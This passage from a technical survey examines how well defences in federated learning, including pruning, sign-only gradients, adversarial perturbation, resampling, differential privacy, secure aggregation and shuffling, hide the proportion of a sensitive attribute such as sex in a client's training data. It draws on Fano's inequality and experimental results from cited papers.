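To measure what the gradient adds to an observer's knowledge, Li and colleagues use the attack's advantage. If $p$ is how often the attack is right and $p^*$ is how often an observer without the gradient would be right by always guessing the most common answer, then

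$$\mathrm{Adv} = \frac{\max(p - p^*,\, 0)}{1 - p^*}$$

An advantage of 0 means the attack does no better than guessing, and 1 means it is always right. In the tests on the Adult census records, the reported success rates imply that $p^*$ was about 68%, so an advantage of 0.94 means the attack was right 98% of the time, and 0.78 means 93%.

The table shows their results for detecting sex in batches of 16, where everyone in a batch had the same sex.

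| Defence | What the observer receives | Static advantage | Adaptive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The full gradient | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Pruning | The largest 1% of entries, and zeros elsewhere | 0 | 0.78 |
| Sign-only gradients | Whether each entry is positive or negative | 0 | Well above 0 |
| Adversarial perturbation | Every entry, shifted by up to 0.005 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Variational information bottleneck | The gradient of a model with a noisy, compressed layer | Well above 0 | About the same |

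Of the defences tested, only DP-SGD, a form of differential privacy, brought the adaptive observer's advantage close to zero, but it made the model less accurate.

### Why pruning and signs fail

Pruning keeps the gradient entries furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero. It defeats the static observer because that observer's classifier was not trained on gradients made almost entirely of zeros. When nearly every entry is zero, most of a random forest's comparisons give the same result for women and men.

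An adaptive observer learns from both the values and the positions of the entries that remain after pruning. If the noise follows a bell curve, the drop in accuracy from 98% to 93% is about what halving the batch size would cause without pruning. An observer could make up for the drop by watching about twice as many fresh batches. This calculation comes from all-or-none batches, and nobody appears to have measured how pruning affects the error of an estimated share in percentage points.

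Sending only the sign of each gradient entry discards its size but can still reveal the share of women in a batch. In the earlier example, the weight from haemoglobin to a neuron had a mean gradient of −0.1 for women and +0.1 for men, so the sign is usually negative for a batch of women and positive for a batch of men. In a mixed batch, the chance of a negative sign rises with the share of women. If the noise is Gaussian, the sign of an entry whose average is close to zero keeps about 64% of the entry's information about a small shift in that average. The sign reveals almost nothing when an entry is strongly positive for both sexes, but a large network has many entries close to zero.

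Sign-only gradients looked like the best defence against the static observer, because they reduced its advantage to zero without making the model less accurate. A hospital that ran only the static test would have chosen them, even though an adaptive observer can bypass them.

The variational information bottleneck changes the model instead of the gradient. It adds a layer that turns each record into random numbers, and a penalty in the loss for information this layer retains about the record. The observer already has the model, including the new layer, which probably explains why the static and adaptive attacks performed alike. Li and colleagues point out that the penalty reduces what the layer retains about the whole record, which doesn't guarantee that the gradient reveals less about sex. The reduction is also gradual, so clients send their early gradients before the penalty has much effect.

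### How perturbation made the attack perfect

Adversarial perturbation is adapted from a method for fooling image classifiers with tiny changes to a picture. The client trains its own classifier to guess the property from a gradient. Before sending a real gradient, it changes the gradient's entries in five small steps, each in the direction that increases this classifier's error.

A simplified example shows how this backfires. Suppose one entry of the batch gradient averages +0.1 for women and −0.1 for men, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group. To disguise the batch, the client subtracts 0.5 from the entry if the patients are women and adds 0.5 if they are men.

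| | Women's average | Men's average | Gap in standard deviations | AUROC, adaptive observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | +0.1 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| After | −0.4 | +0.4 | 4 | above 0.99 |

A static observer now mistakes nearly every batch of women for men and vice versa. Its advantage is 0 because the formula scores consistent errors the same as random guesses. But the same shift appears in an adaptive observer's shadow gradients, so it learns that a negative value now indicates women, and the gap it can use is four times as wide as before. In the real defence, each gradient entry moves by at most 0.005, but the shifts form a consistent pattern across thousands of entries.

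A defence that shifts the gradient can add information about the property, because the client must use the true property to choose the direction of the shift. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, since it applies only when the defended gradient depends on the property solely through the original gradient.

The same difficulty arises with finished models. In *Lessons Learned*, Stock, Wettlaufer and colleagues (2022) developed "property unlearning", which adjusts a trained model until a particular full-parameter attack can no longer infer a property. It stopped the attack it was trained against but did not protect against other attacks on the same property. They found that different attacks relied on different parts of the model.

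### What Fano's inequality guarantees

A defence that holds against every observer has to reduce the information in the gradient. Li and colleagues make this precise with Fano's inequality, a standard theorem that limits how often anyone can guess a hidden value correctly. Let $A$ be the hidden answer, such as the bin that contains the share of women, and let $J$ be the number of possible answers. Let $\tilde g$ be the gradient as sent and $e$ the probability that the observer's guess is wrong. Measuring information in bits,

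$$H(A) - I(A;\tilde g) \;\le\; H_2(e) + e\log_2(J-1)$$

Here $H(A)$ is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing the gradient, and $I(A;\tilde g)$ is the mutual information, so the left side is the uncertainty that remains. The right side is an upper limit on that uncertainty for an observer with error rate $e$. Correcting a guess requires knowing whether it was wrong, which takes $H_2(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$ bits on average, and, if it was wrong, which of the other $J-1$ answers was right.

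Since $H_2(e)$ is never more than one bit, replacing it with 1 gives a simpler bound on the error rate:

$$e \;\ge\; \frac{H(A) - I(A;\tilde g) - 1}{\log_2(J-1)}$$

For six equally likely bins, $H(A) = \log_2 6 = 2.58$ and $\log_2 5 = 2.32$, so $e \ge (1.58 - I)/2.32$. The table shows the highest success rate that each version allows.

| Information in the gradient | Simplified bound | Full inequality |
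|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 17% |
| 0.1 bits | 36% | 32% |
| 0.5 bits | 53% | 53% |
| 1 bit | 75% | 70% |

An observer with no information can only guess and is right one time in six, which matches the full inequality. The simplified bound allows a success rate of up to 32%, so it is loose when little information reaches the observer.

The simplified bound does not constrain the error rate for a yes-or-no property. With $J = 2$, the denominator is $\log_2 1 = 0$, and the numerator is zero or less because $H(A)$ is at most one bit and the bound subtracts 1. The full inequality still works, and reduces to $H_2(e) \ge H(A) - I(A;\tilde g)$. If both answers are equally likely, a gradient that carries 0.1 bits about the property allows a success rate of at most 68%. To keep every observer's success rate below 55%, the gradient would have to carry less than about 0.007 bits.

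The inequality can also be used in reverse, to calculate the minimum amount of information leaked from an attack's success rate. On Adult, an observer who always guesses the more common sex is right 68% of the time, so the initial uncertainty is 0.90 bits. The adaptive attack on pruned gradients was wrong 7% of the time, which leaves at most 0.36 bits of uncertainty. The pruned gradient therefore leaked at least 0.54 of the 0.90 bits.

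Compression is a poor defence for a proportion because so little information is needed to express one. A yes-or-no property needs at most one bit and the six bins need 2.58, while even 1% of a gradient with 67,716 entries is 677 numbers. Whole records contain far more information, so compression should hinder their reconstruction more, but the protection is still incomplete. In *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022) developed an attack on images that exposes weaknesses in quantised, sparsified and perturbed gradients, and they argue that nobody should treat privacy as a by-product of compression. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an attack on text still succeeded 65% of the time after clients pruned 90% of the entries, and about 25% after they pruned 99%.

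Fano's inequality is more useful for explaining why attacks fail than for certifying a defence. It counts a guess in the neighbouring bin as wrong, so a low success rate does not rule out a fairly accurate estimate. The bound also depends on the total information from all rounds. If the rounds are independent given the bin, 50 gradients with 0.05 bits each could together reveal up to 2.5 bits, nearly enough to identify the bin.

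Mutual information is also hard to measure, because it depends on the unknown distribution of gradients with thousands of entries. Mo and colleagues instead use $\mathcal{V}$-information, which measures only what a chosen family of classifiers can extract from a layer's gradients. This is easier to estimate, but a low value doesn't rule out leakage to an observer with a better classifier.

### Resampling the data to a fixed share

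Instead of hiding the share of women in the gradient, a hospital can change the share in the data it trains on. If every hospital resamples its patients so that a share $t$ are women, choosing at random within each sex, the expected batch gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[g] = \mu_0 + t\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

The hospital's true share $\alpha$ no longer appears. An observer who knows about the defence and has perfect shadow data would recover only $t$, which everyone already knows. The same holds under FedAvg if the number of local steps does not depend on $\alpha$. The share in random batches will still vary around $t$, but that variation carries no information about $\alpha$.

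Suri and colleagues tested this on finished models with under-sampling, which discards records from the larger group, and over-sampling, which repeats records from the smaller one. The observer used the KL attack to distinguish an original share of 50% from a range of others. The table shows the attack's average accuracy, where guessing is right 50% of the time. For the last column, the observer applied the same under-sampling to the data for its shadow models.

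| Data and property | No defence | Over-sampling | Under-sampling | Under-sampling, adaptive observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census19, sex | 82.5% | 51.9% | 56.7% | 80.4% |
| CelebA, sex | 85.3% | 53.8% | 53.7% | 64.7% |
| Hand X-rays, age | 99.8% | 60.2% | 59.1% | 50.0% |

Both methods lowered the models' own accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points. But on census data, the adaptive observer regained almost all the attack performance it had lost to under-sampling. The paper's main text describes adaptive attacks as unlikely to be effective, which is consistent with its unsuccessful attempts to identify the discarded records but not with this result.

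A likely explanation is the amount of data left after balancing. A dataset of 1,000 people keeps all its records if 50% are women, but only 400 if 20% are. A model trained on 400 people makes somewhat different predictions from one trained on 1,000, even if both datasets are balanced.

Federated learning could reveal the same thing more directly, because the server usually weights each hospital by its number of records. Suppose a hospital with 800 patients, 30% of them women, balances its data by keeping all 240 women and only 240 of the men, so it reports 480 records. Anyone who knows that it treated 800 patients can work out that the smaller group has 240, so the share of women is either 30% or 70%. Under FedAvg with batches of 32, the hospital would also take 15 local steps per pass instead of 25, which would change the size of its update. Hospitals could prevent both leaks by agreeing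 to train on the same fixed number of records.

Over-sampling keeps all the data but would use each woman's record 2.3 times on average. Suri and colleagues warn that repetition can change the model's accuracy for each group, and that an observer could learn to recognise this change. For photographs, they also tried adding altered copies instead of exact ones. The attack was then right 61.0% of the time, more often than with exact copies.

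Resampling has other costs:

- The hospital has to know which property to protect and have it recorded for every patient. It can delete sex from the training records only after using it to balance them.
- Balancing one property leaves the others exposed. Three yes-or-no properties make eight combinations, and the rarest one limits how much data under-sampling can keep.
- Rare properties are expensive to balance. If 5% of patients have HIV, under-sampling to 50% discards 90% of the records. A target nearer the typical share wastes less.
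- Some groups may get a worse model. In the X-ray experiments, precision changed by as much as 20% in opposite directions for different groups.

Rebalancing the data can't help a client whose records all have the same value for the sensitive feature. For example, a phone with one owner has no records from the other sex to add, and discarding its owner's records would leave it with no data.

Suri and colleagues call the effect of federated training on their attacks "largely unexplored", and no published experiment appears to have tested resampling against an observer of gradients. The formula gives good reason to expect resampling to work better against such an observer than pruning or perturbation, but the census result shows that a resampled dataset can reveal its original make-up in ways the formula doesn't account for.

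### Other changes to the data and the training

Less targeted changes have protected trained models less well. Suri and colleagues flipped a random 40% of the training labels on Census19, which lowered the KL attack's average accuracy from 82.5% to 70.0% and the model's from 77.9% to 74.9%. Flipping the same share of labels on CelebA left a model barely better than guessing. They also tried adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand small changes to its inputs. At moderate strength, this raised the attack's accuracy on CelebA from 85.3% to 88.3% when the property was sex. The attack's accuracy fell, to 58.9%, only at a strength that also cut the model's accuracy from 91.6% to 75.7%.

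Naidu (2026), in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, argues that balanced data alone guarantees little and that the defence should rely on a fairness penalty. The method takes a model trained on one group and fine-tunes it on the other, mixing in some of the original data. The penalty pushes the model towards the same true and false positive rates in both groups. For a census model trained on men, this cut the difference in accuracy between men and women from 14.3 to 2.5 percentage points. The observer in these tests used only that difference, so it was much weaker than the KL attack.

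Fine-tuning after training cannot protect gradients that the clients have already sent. Applying the penalty throughout training might not help either, because groups with equal error rates can still have different gradients. In the haemoglobin example, the model was equally wrong about women and men, but their mean gradients had opposite signs.

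## Differential privacy and the proportions of a dataset

Of the defences that Li and colleagues tested, only DP-SGD stopped an observer who knew which defence the client was using. DP-SGD trains a model under differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one record can affect what an observer sees. But limiting the effect of each record does not necessarily hide a proportion that depends on all the records together, such as the share of women among a hospital's patients.

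### What the guarantee covers

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in a single record. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for all neighbours $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means the output would look much the same with or without any given patient. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one patient can make an output at most about 1.11 times as likely, while at $\varepsilon = 8$ the limit is about 3,000 times. The term $\delta$, often set to $10^{-5}$, allows for rare exceptions.

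DP-SGD changes the batch gradient in two ways. The client clips each record's gradient, which means shrinking it if it is longer than a fixed length $C$. It then adds random noise with standard deviation $s$ to every entry of the sum:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{k}\left(\sum_{i \in b} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \|g_i\|/C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, s^2 I)\right)$$

Clipping ensures that adding or removing one record changes the gradient sum by at most $C$, and the noise masks changes of that size. Li and colleagues calculate $\varepsilon$ for one step as $C\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}/s$, so doubling the noise's standard deviation $s$ halves $\varepsilon$.

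The guarantee weakens with every further step that uses the same data. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) gives an example in which each round has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1. After 1,000 rounds, simple addition gives a total $\varepsilon$ of 100, and a tighter calculation gives about 24.

### From one record to a share

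A hospital could satisfy differential privacy and still publish its share of women almost exactly. Suppose it has 1,000 patients and adds enough random noise to the number of women to achieve $\varepsilon = 1$ before publishing it. Replacing one patient changes the count by at most one, so noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 patients is enough. The published share is off by about 0.14 percentage points. Li and colleagues point out that differential privacy is designed to preserve the statistics of a dataset while protecting the individuals in it.

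Moving the share from $\alpha_0$ to $\alpha_1$ in a dataset of $n$ records means replacing $|\alpha_1 - \alpha_0|\,n$ of them. Applying the definition once for each replaced record gives a limit for the whole change. With $\delta = 0$,

$$P[M(D_0) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon\,|\alpha_1 - \alpha_0|\,n}\; P[M(D_1) \in S]$$

For a hospital with 1,000 patients, a shift of ten percentage points changes 100 records, so the effective $\varepsilon$ is 100 times as large as for a single record. The table shows the highest success rate this allows an observer who guesses which of two equally likely datasets was used.

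| $\varepsilon$ for all of training | Limit when one record differs | Effective $\varepsilon$ for a ten-point shift | Limit for the ten-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 1 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10 | above 99.9% |
| 1 | 73% | 100 | practically 100% |

The calculation treats replacing a record as one step. Some definitions count only adding or removing a record as a step, so each replacement takes two steps and the effective $\varepsilon$ doubles. The exceptions allowed by $\delta$ also accumulate. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, they add up to more than 1 over the 100 records, so the inequality rules nothing out.

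Smaller hospitals get more protection from the same $\varepsilon$. At the smallest hospital in the Brazilian network, which had 86 patients, a shift of ten percentage points changes only about nine records. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, an observer trying to tell the two proportions apart would be right at most 71% of the time.

### How much the noise hides

A weak guarantee does not prove that the share leaks, but the formula for the gradient suggests that it will. The added noise averages zero, so the expected gradient is still $\mu_0 + \alpha(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are now the means of the clipped gradients. An observer can therefore average out the noise over many rounds. If $\rho$ is the standard deviation of the added noise divided by the natural spread within each group, the earlier standard error becomes

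$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\alpha) = \sqrt{\frac{(1 + \rho^2/k)/d^2 + \alpha(1-\alpha)}{km}}$$

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the groups are half a standard deviation apart, 30% of patients are women and the observer sees gradients from 6,400 records. It assumes that a record's clipped gradient has length $C$ and varies equally in 100 directions, so its natural spread is about $C/10$ in each direction. Errors are in percentage points.

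| Added noise | $\varepsilon$ per step | Error, 400 batches of 16 | Error, 50 batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No guarantee | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| $s = C$ | 4.8 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| $s = 5C$ | 0.97 | 31 | 11 |

Without noise, batch size still makes no difference. With noise, larger batches reveal the share more precisely, because the client adds noise once per batch. If each record appears in only one batch, both batch sizes give every patient the same formal protection, but at the highest noise level the observer's error is 31 points with the smaller batches and 11 with the larger ones.

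### Testing DP-SGD with two attacks

Li and colleagues tested DP-SGD on the Adult census records, using batches of 16 people of the same sex. They first ran their usual attack, which shortens the gradient with max pooling. They then replaced max pooling with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of gradients varies most, and kept 50 of those directions.

| $\varepsilon$ per step | How the observer shortens the gradient | AUROC | Correct answers | Advantage |
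|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96.9 | Max pooling | 0.30 | 57% | 0.0001 |
| 96.9 | PCA | 0.98 | 94% | 0.82 |
| 6.46 | PCA | 0.70 | 70% | 0.06 |

At the lower noise level, DP-SGD looks like a complete defence if the observer uses max pooling but a poor one if the observer uses PCA, even though the gradient contained the same information in both tests. Max pooling keeps the largest entry in each group of three, which is often the one with the most noise. Each principal component is a weighted sum of thousands of entries, so independent noise largely cancels while a pattern shared by many entries adds up.

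The AUROC of 0.30 in the first result means that the attack usually ranked the batches in the wrong order. A gradient with no information would give 0.5, and reversing the attack's answers would have given 0.70. As with adversarial perturbation, the advantage does not show such consistent errors.

An $\varepsilon$ of 96.9 offered no meaningful guarantee, since $e^{96.9}$ is about $10^{42}$. A client that chose this setting would have been relying on the failure of one attack. The standard proof of the formula also covers only values of $\varepsilon$ below 1, and an exact calculation for the same noise gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 280.

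Reducing the PCA attack's advantage to 0.06 took 15 times as much noise. Its AUROC was still 0.70, well above guessing. An observer who could combine ten independent signals of that strength would reach an AUROC of about 0.95.

The noise also makes the model less accurate. Li and colleagues compared protection and accuracy using noise no stronger than the level that PCA could overcome, so their comparison does not measure how much accuracy is lost at the level that worked. They say better algorithms can reduce this loss, citing research on centralised training in which the best versions of DP-SGD protected privacy better than most informal defences at similar accuracy.

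Suri and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about finished models. In their tests, noise-based defences, including differentially private training, gave little protection against distribution inference. They note that such defences protect individual records and were not designed to hide the distribution.

### Protecting a whole client

Differential privacy can protect the proportions of a client's dataset if neighbours are defined by client instead of by record. Under this client-level protection, two federations are neighbours if they differ only in whether one particular client takes part. The guarantee then covers everything that depends on that client's data, including its share of women, however many records it has. Melis and colleagues note that client-level protection limits all the attacks in their paper, whereas record-level protection limits only membership inference.

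The usual method treats each client's whole update the way DP-SGD treats a single record. The server clips each update to a maximum length $C$, sums the clipped updates and adds noise in proportion to $C$. The noise needed to hide one client does not depend on how many others there are, so its effect on the average shrinks as more clients join. With few clients, the noise can be much larger than the update. For a model with 67,716 parameters, noise with a standard deviation of $C$ in each entry has a length of about $260C$. Averaged over 30 clients, this is $8.7C$, while the average update can be no longer than $C$. With 10,000 clients, the noise shrinks to $0.026C$.

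Training can tolerate a noise vector larger than the update itself, because the noise points in a new direction each round and partly cancels out over many rounds. Too much noise still prevents learning, as when Melis and colleagues tried client-level differential privacy in their federations of up to 30 participants and the shared model failed to converge.

### Local and central noise

Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, repeated this experiment with weaker guarantees and compared local with central differential privacy. In the local version, each participant trains with DP-SGD, which protects its individual records. In the central version, the server clips the updates and adds noise, which protects whole participants.

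The model learned to recognise gender in face photographs, and an attacker among the participants tried to infer race. Only the attacker and the target had photographs with the property. Each participant trained for ten local epochs in each of 300 rounds. The table gives the model's accuracy.

| Defence | 5 participants | 10 participants | 20 participants | 30 participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
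| None | 90% | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Local, $\varepsilon = 10.7$ | 83% | 81% | 78% | 68% |
| Central, $\varepsilon = 8.1$ | 85% | 83% | 79% | 73% |
| Central, $\varepsilon = 4.7$ | 59% | 57% | 53% | 51% |

With central noise at $\varepsilon = 4.7$, the model was almost useless. The other two settings gave a usable model, so Naseri and colleagues ran the property attack against those. Its AUROC barely changed:

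| Defence | 5 participants | 10 participants | 20 participants | 30 participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Local, $\varepsilon = 10.7$ | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Central, $\varepsilon = 8.1$ | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.45 |

Adding participants weakened the attack far more than adding noise did. The AUROC was 0.97 with five participants. Under the $\sqrt{K}$ rule for dilution, it should have fallen to about 0.76 with 30, but the attack did no better than guessing. Long local training may explain some of the difference.

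The failure of local noise is consistent with the group privacy calculation, in which a guarantee of ε = 10.7 for one photograph becomes meaningless for a target with hundreds of photographs. Naseri and colleagues also say that converting a record-level guarantee to a client-level one gives a very loose bound.

Central noise protects a client's whole dataset, including its proportions, but an $\varepsilon$ of 8.1 is too large to give a useful guarantee. The definition compares training with and without a client, so replacing one possible dataset with another at the same client counts as a removal and an addition, which doubles $\varepsilon$ to 16.2. At that value, the guarantee allows an observer to tell the two datasets apart more than 99.99% of the time. Even the setting that ruined the model allows about 99.99%. To keep the limit at 73%, a federation would need an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5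 before doubling.

Similar noise hid individual records much better. In a test with four participants and hospital discharge data, local noise with an $\varepsilon$ of 8.6 reduced the accuracy of the server's active membership attack from 71% to 59%, where random guessing would score 50%. Central noise with an $\varepsilon$ of 5.8 reduced the accuracy of a participant's active attack from 66% to 52%. The model's own accuracy fell from 56% to 48% with local noise and to 45% with central noise. A hospital that tested only membership inference could therefore conclude that its noise was adequate while the share of women in its data remained exposed.

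Central noise also protects only against observers who see the shared model after the server adds it. The server itself receives each hospital's original update. To protect against the server, the hospitals have to add the noise themselves or hide their individual updates from it.

### Distributed noise and secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets clients divide the noise among themselves. If 21 hospitals need noise with a standard deviation of $s$ in their combined update, each can add noise with a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{21}$, or about $0.22s$, because the server receives only the sum. If every hospital added $s$ on its own, the sum would have 4.6 times as much noise as necessary. This reduction depends on the other hospitals adding their share of the noise and not revealing it to the server.

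This arrangement can provide client-level protection without a trusted server, but it still needs many clients. Wei and colleagues reproduce an overview of earlier experiments. Almost all the studies in it that combined client-level protection with secure aggregation used at least 100 clients, and several used thousands. Many of the studies that protected only single records used 10 or 20.

Wei and colleagues' system, DDP-SA, protects proportions less than its description suggests. Each client clips its records' gradients, adds noise and splits the result into random-looking shares, which it sends to several intermediate servers. The main server can recover only the total. Each client scales its noise to a single clipped record, so the privacy guarantee covers single records, although the paper describes it as client-level. Each client also adds the full amount of noise instead of a fraction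 of it.

Wei and colleagues state that DDP-SA significantly reduces property inference, but their experiments do not test such an attack. They trained a three-parameter model to learn the equation $y = x_1 + x_2 + 1$, using two to six clients with data from the same distribution. The proportion of records with a given property would therefore have differed between clients only by chance.

With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the model explained 97% of the variation in the test data, compared with 94% for local noise alone and almost 100% without noise. Secure aggregation does not change the sum of the noisy gradients, apart from rounding, so it should not make the model more accurate than local noise alone. The reason for the gap between 94% and 97% is unclear.

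### Local noise followed by shuffling

A different approach uses an intermediary to remove names from the clients' updates and shuffle the updates before they reach the server. *IntraShuffler* tests how much a server can still infer when clients add local noise before shuffling. The main experiments used household electricity data and 200 clients, 20 of which took part in each round. Clients chose different noise levels, with $\varepsilon$ between 0.5 and 8 per round.

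The server needs to know each update's $\varepsilon$ because it gives noisier updates less weight. It can also use $\varepsilon$ to remove some of the noise. In the experiments, the server trained a neural network on artificial pairs of clean and noisy gradients, then applied it to the clients' updates. It used a second model to place each client in a broad group, such as households active by day or by night. The server linked updates from the same client with 18% accuracy before removing noise and 76% after.

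The paper's own defence groups clients with similar noise levels into buckets and shuffles each parameter separately within a bucket, so an update that reaches the server combines values from several clients. The table shows how often the server inferred the right group.

| Clients | Local noise | Local noise, whole updates shuffled | Local noise, parameters shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78% | 69% | 33% |
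| $\varepsilon$ up to 1 | 41% | 38% | 32% |
| $\varepsilon$ above 1, up to 4 | 63% | 55% | 34% |
| $\varepsilon$ above 4 | 81% | 72% | 36% |

Shuffling whole updates helped only a little, because each update still reflected one client's data. According to the paper, shuffling parameters made the attack little better than guessing and left the model almost as accurate as shuffling whole updates did. In one forecasting test, the error was 0.393 with parameter shuffling and 0.392 with whole-update shuffling.

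The attack infers broad groups, so these results do not measure the error in an estimated share. Shuffling parameters leaves each parameter's total unchanged, so the server can still estimate the average share of women across a bucket. If one gradient entry separated the sexes clearly despite the noise, the server could use its values to infer that some hospital had an unusually high share of women, though not which one.

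The defence needs a shuffler that does not cooperate with the server and enough clients in each bucket. *IntraShuffler* merges buckets that are too small, but a federation of only a few hospitals would give each hospital little anonymity, whatever the grouping.

### Guarantees for a proportion

Some definitions of privacy do not protect the proportion of records with a sensitive feature, even though they sound as if they do. Li and colleagues use per-attribute differential privacy, which compares two records that differ only in one attribute, such as the patient's sex. They tested it on census data with 14 attributes, using artificial records designed to make the change as visible as possible. The measured $\varepsilon$ was 16 to 26 times smaller than the standard calculation for DP-SGD gives, which is reassuring for an individual. But once the hospitals have deleted sex from their records,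 changing a patient's recorded sex does not affect the gradient. The definition is then satisfied with $\varepsilon = 0$, even though the blood values still reveal the share of women.

Distribution privacy addresses the share directly. It replaces neighbouring datasets with chosen pairs of distributions, such as patients of whom 30% are women and patients of whom 40% are. For every chosen pair $P_0$ and $P_1$, in either order, a procedure must satisfy

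$$P_{D \sim P_0}[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, P_{D \sim P_1}[M(D) \in S] + \delta$$

Attribute privacy, a related idea, protects a summary of one sensitive column, such as the share of women, and accounts for that column's correlations with other columns.

In the earlier example, a hospital might want an observer to be right at most 55% of the time when choosing between 30% and 40% women, after 50 rounds with batches of 128. The standard error of the observer's estimate would then need to rise from 2.6 to about 40 percentage points. To do this, the hospital would have to add noise about 16 times as large as the natural variation between batch gradients along the direction that separates the sexes. Hiding the difference between 20% and 60% would take four times as much noise.

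The hospital could add this noise only along that direction, which would disturb the rest of the gradient less than DP-SGD does. However, it would have to recalculate the direction whenever the model changed, and the noise would disrupt anything useful the model could learn from that direction, such as how haemoglobin relates to mortality. An observer might still detect the share from differences in the spread of women's and men's gradients. The noise would protect only the chosen property, and only if the assumed distributions were accurate. For one known property, resampling to a fixed share removes the difference in the mean without adding noise, if the hospital has enough patients of both sexes.
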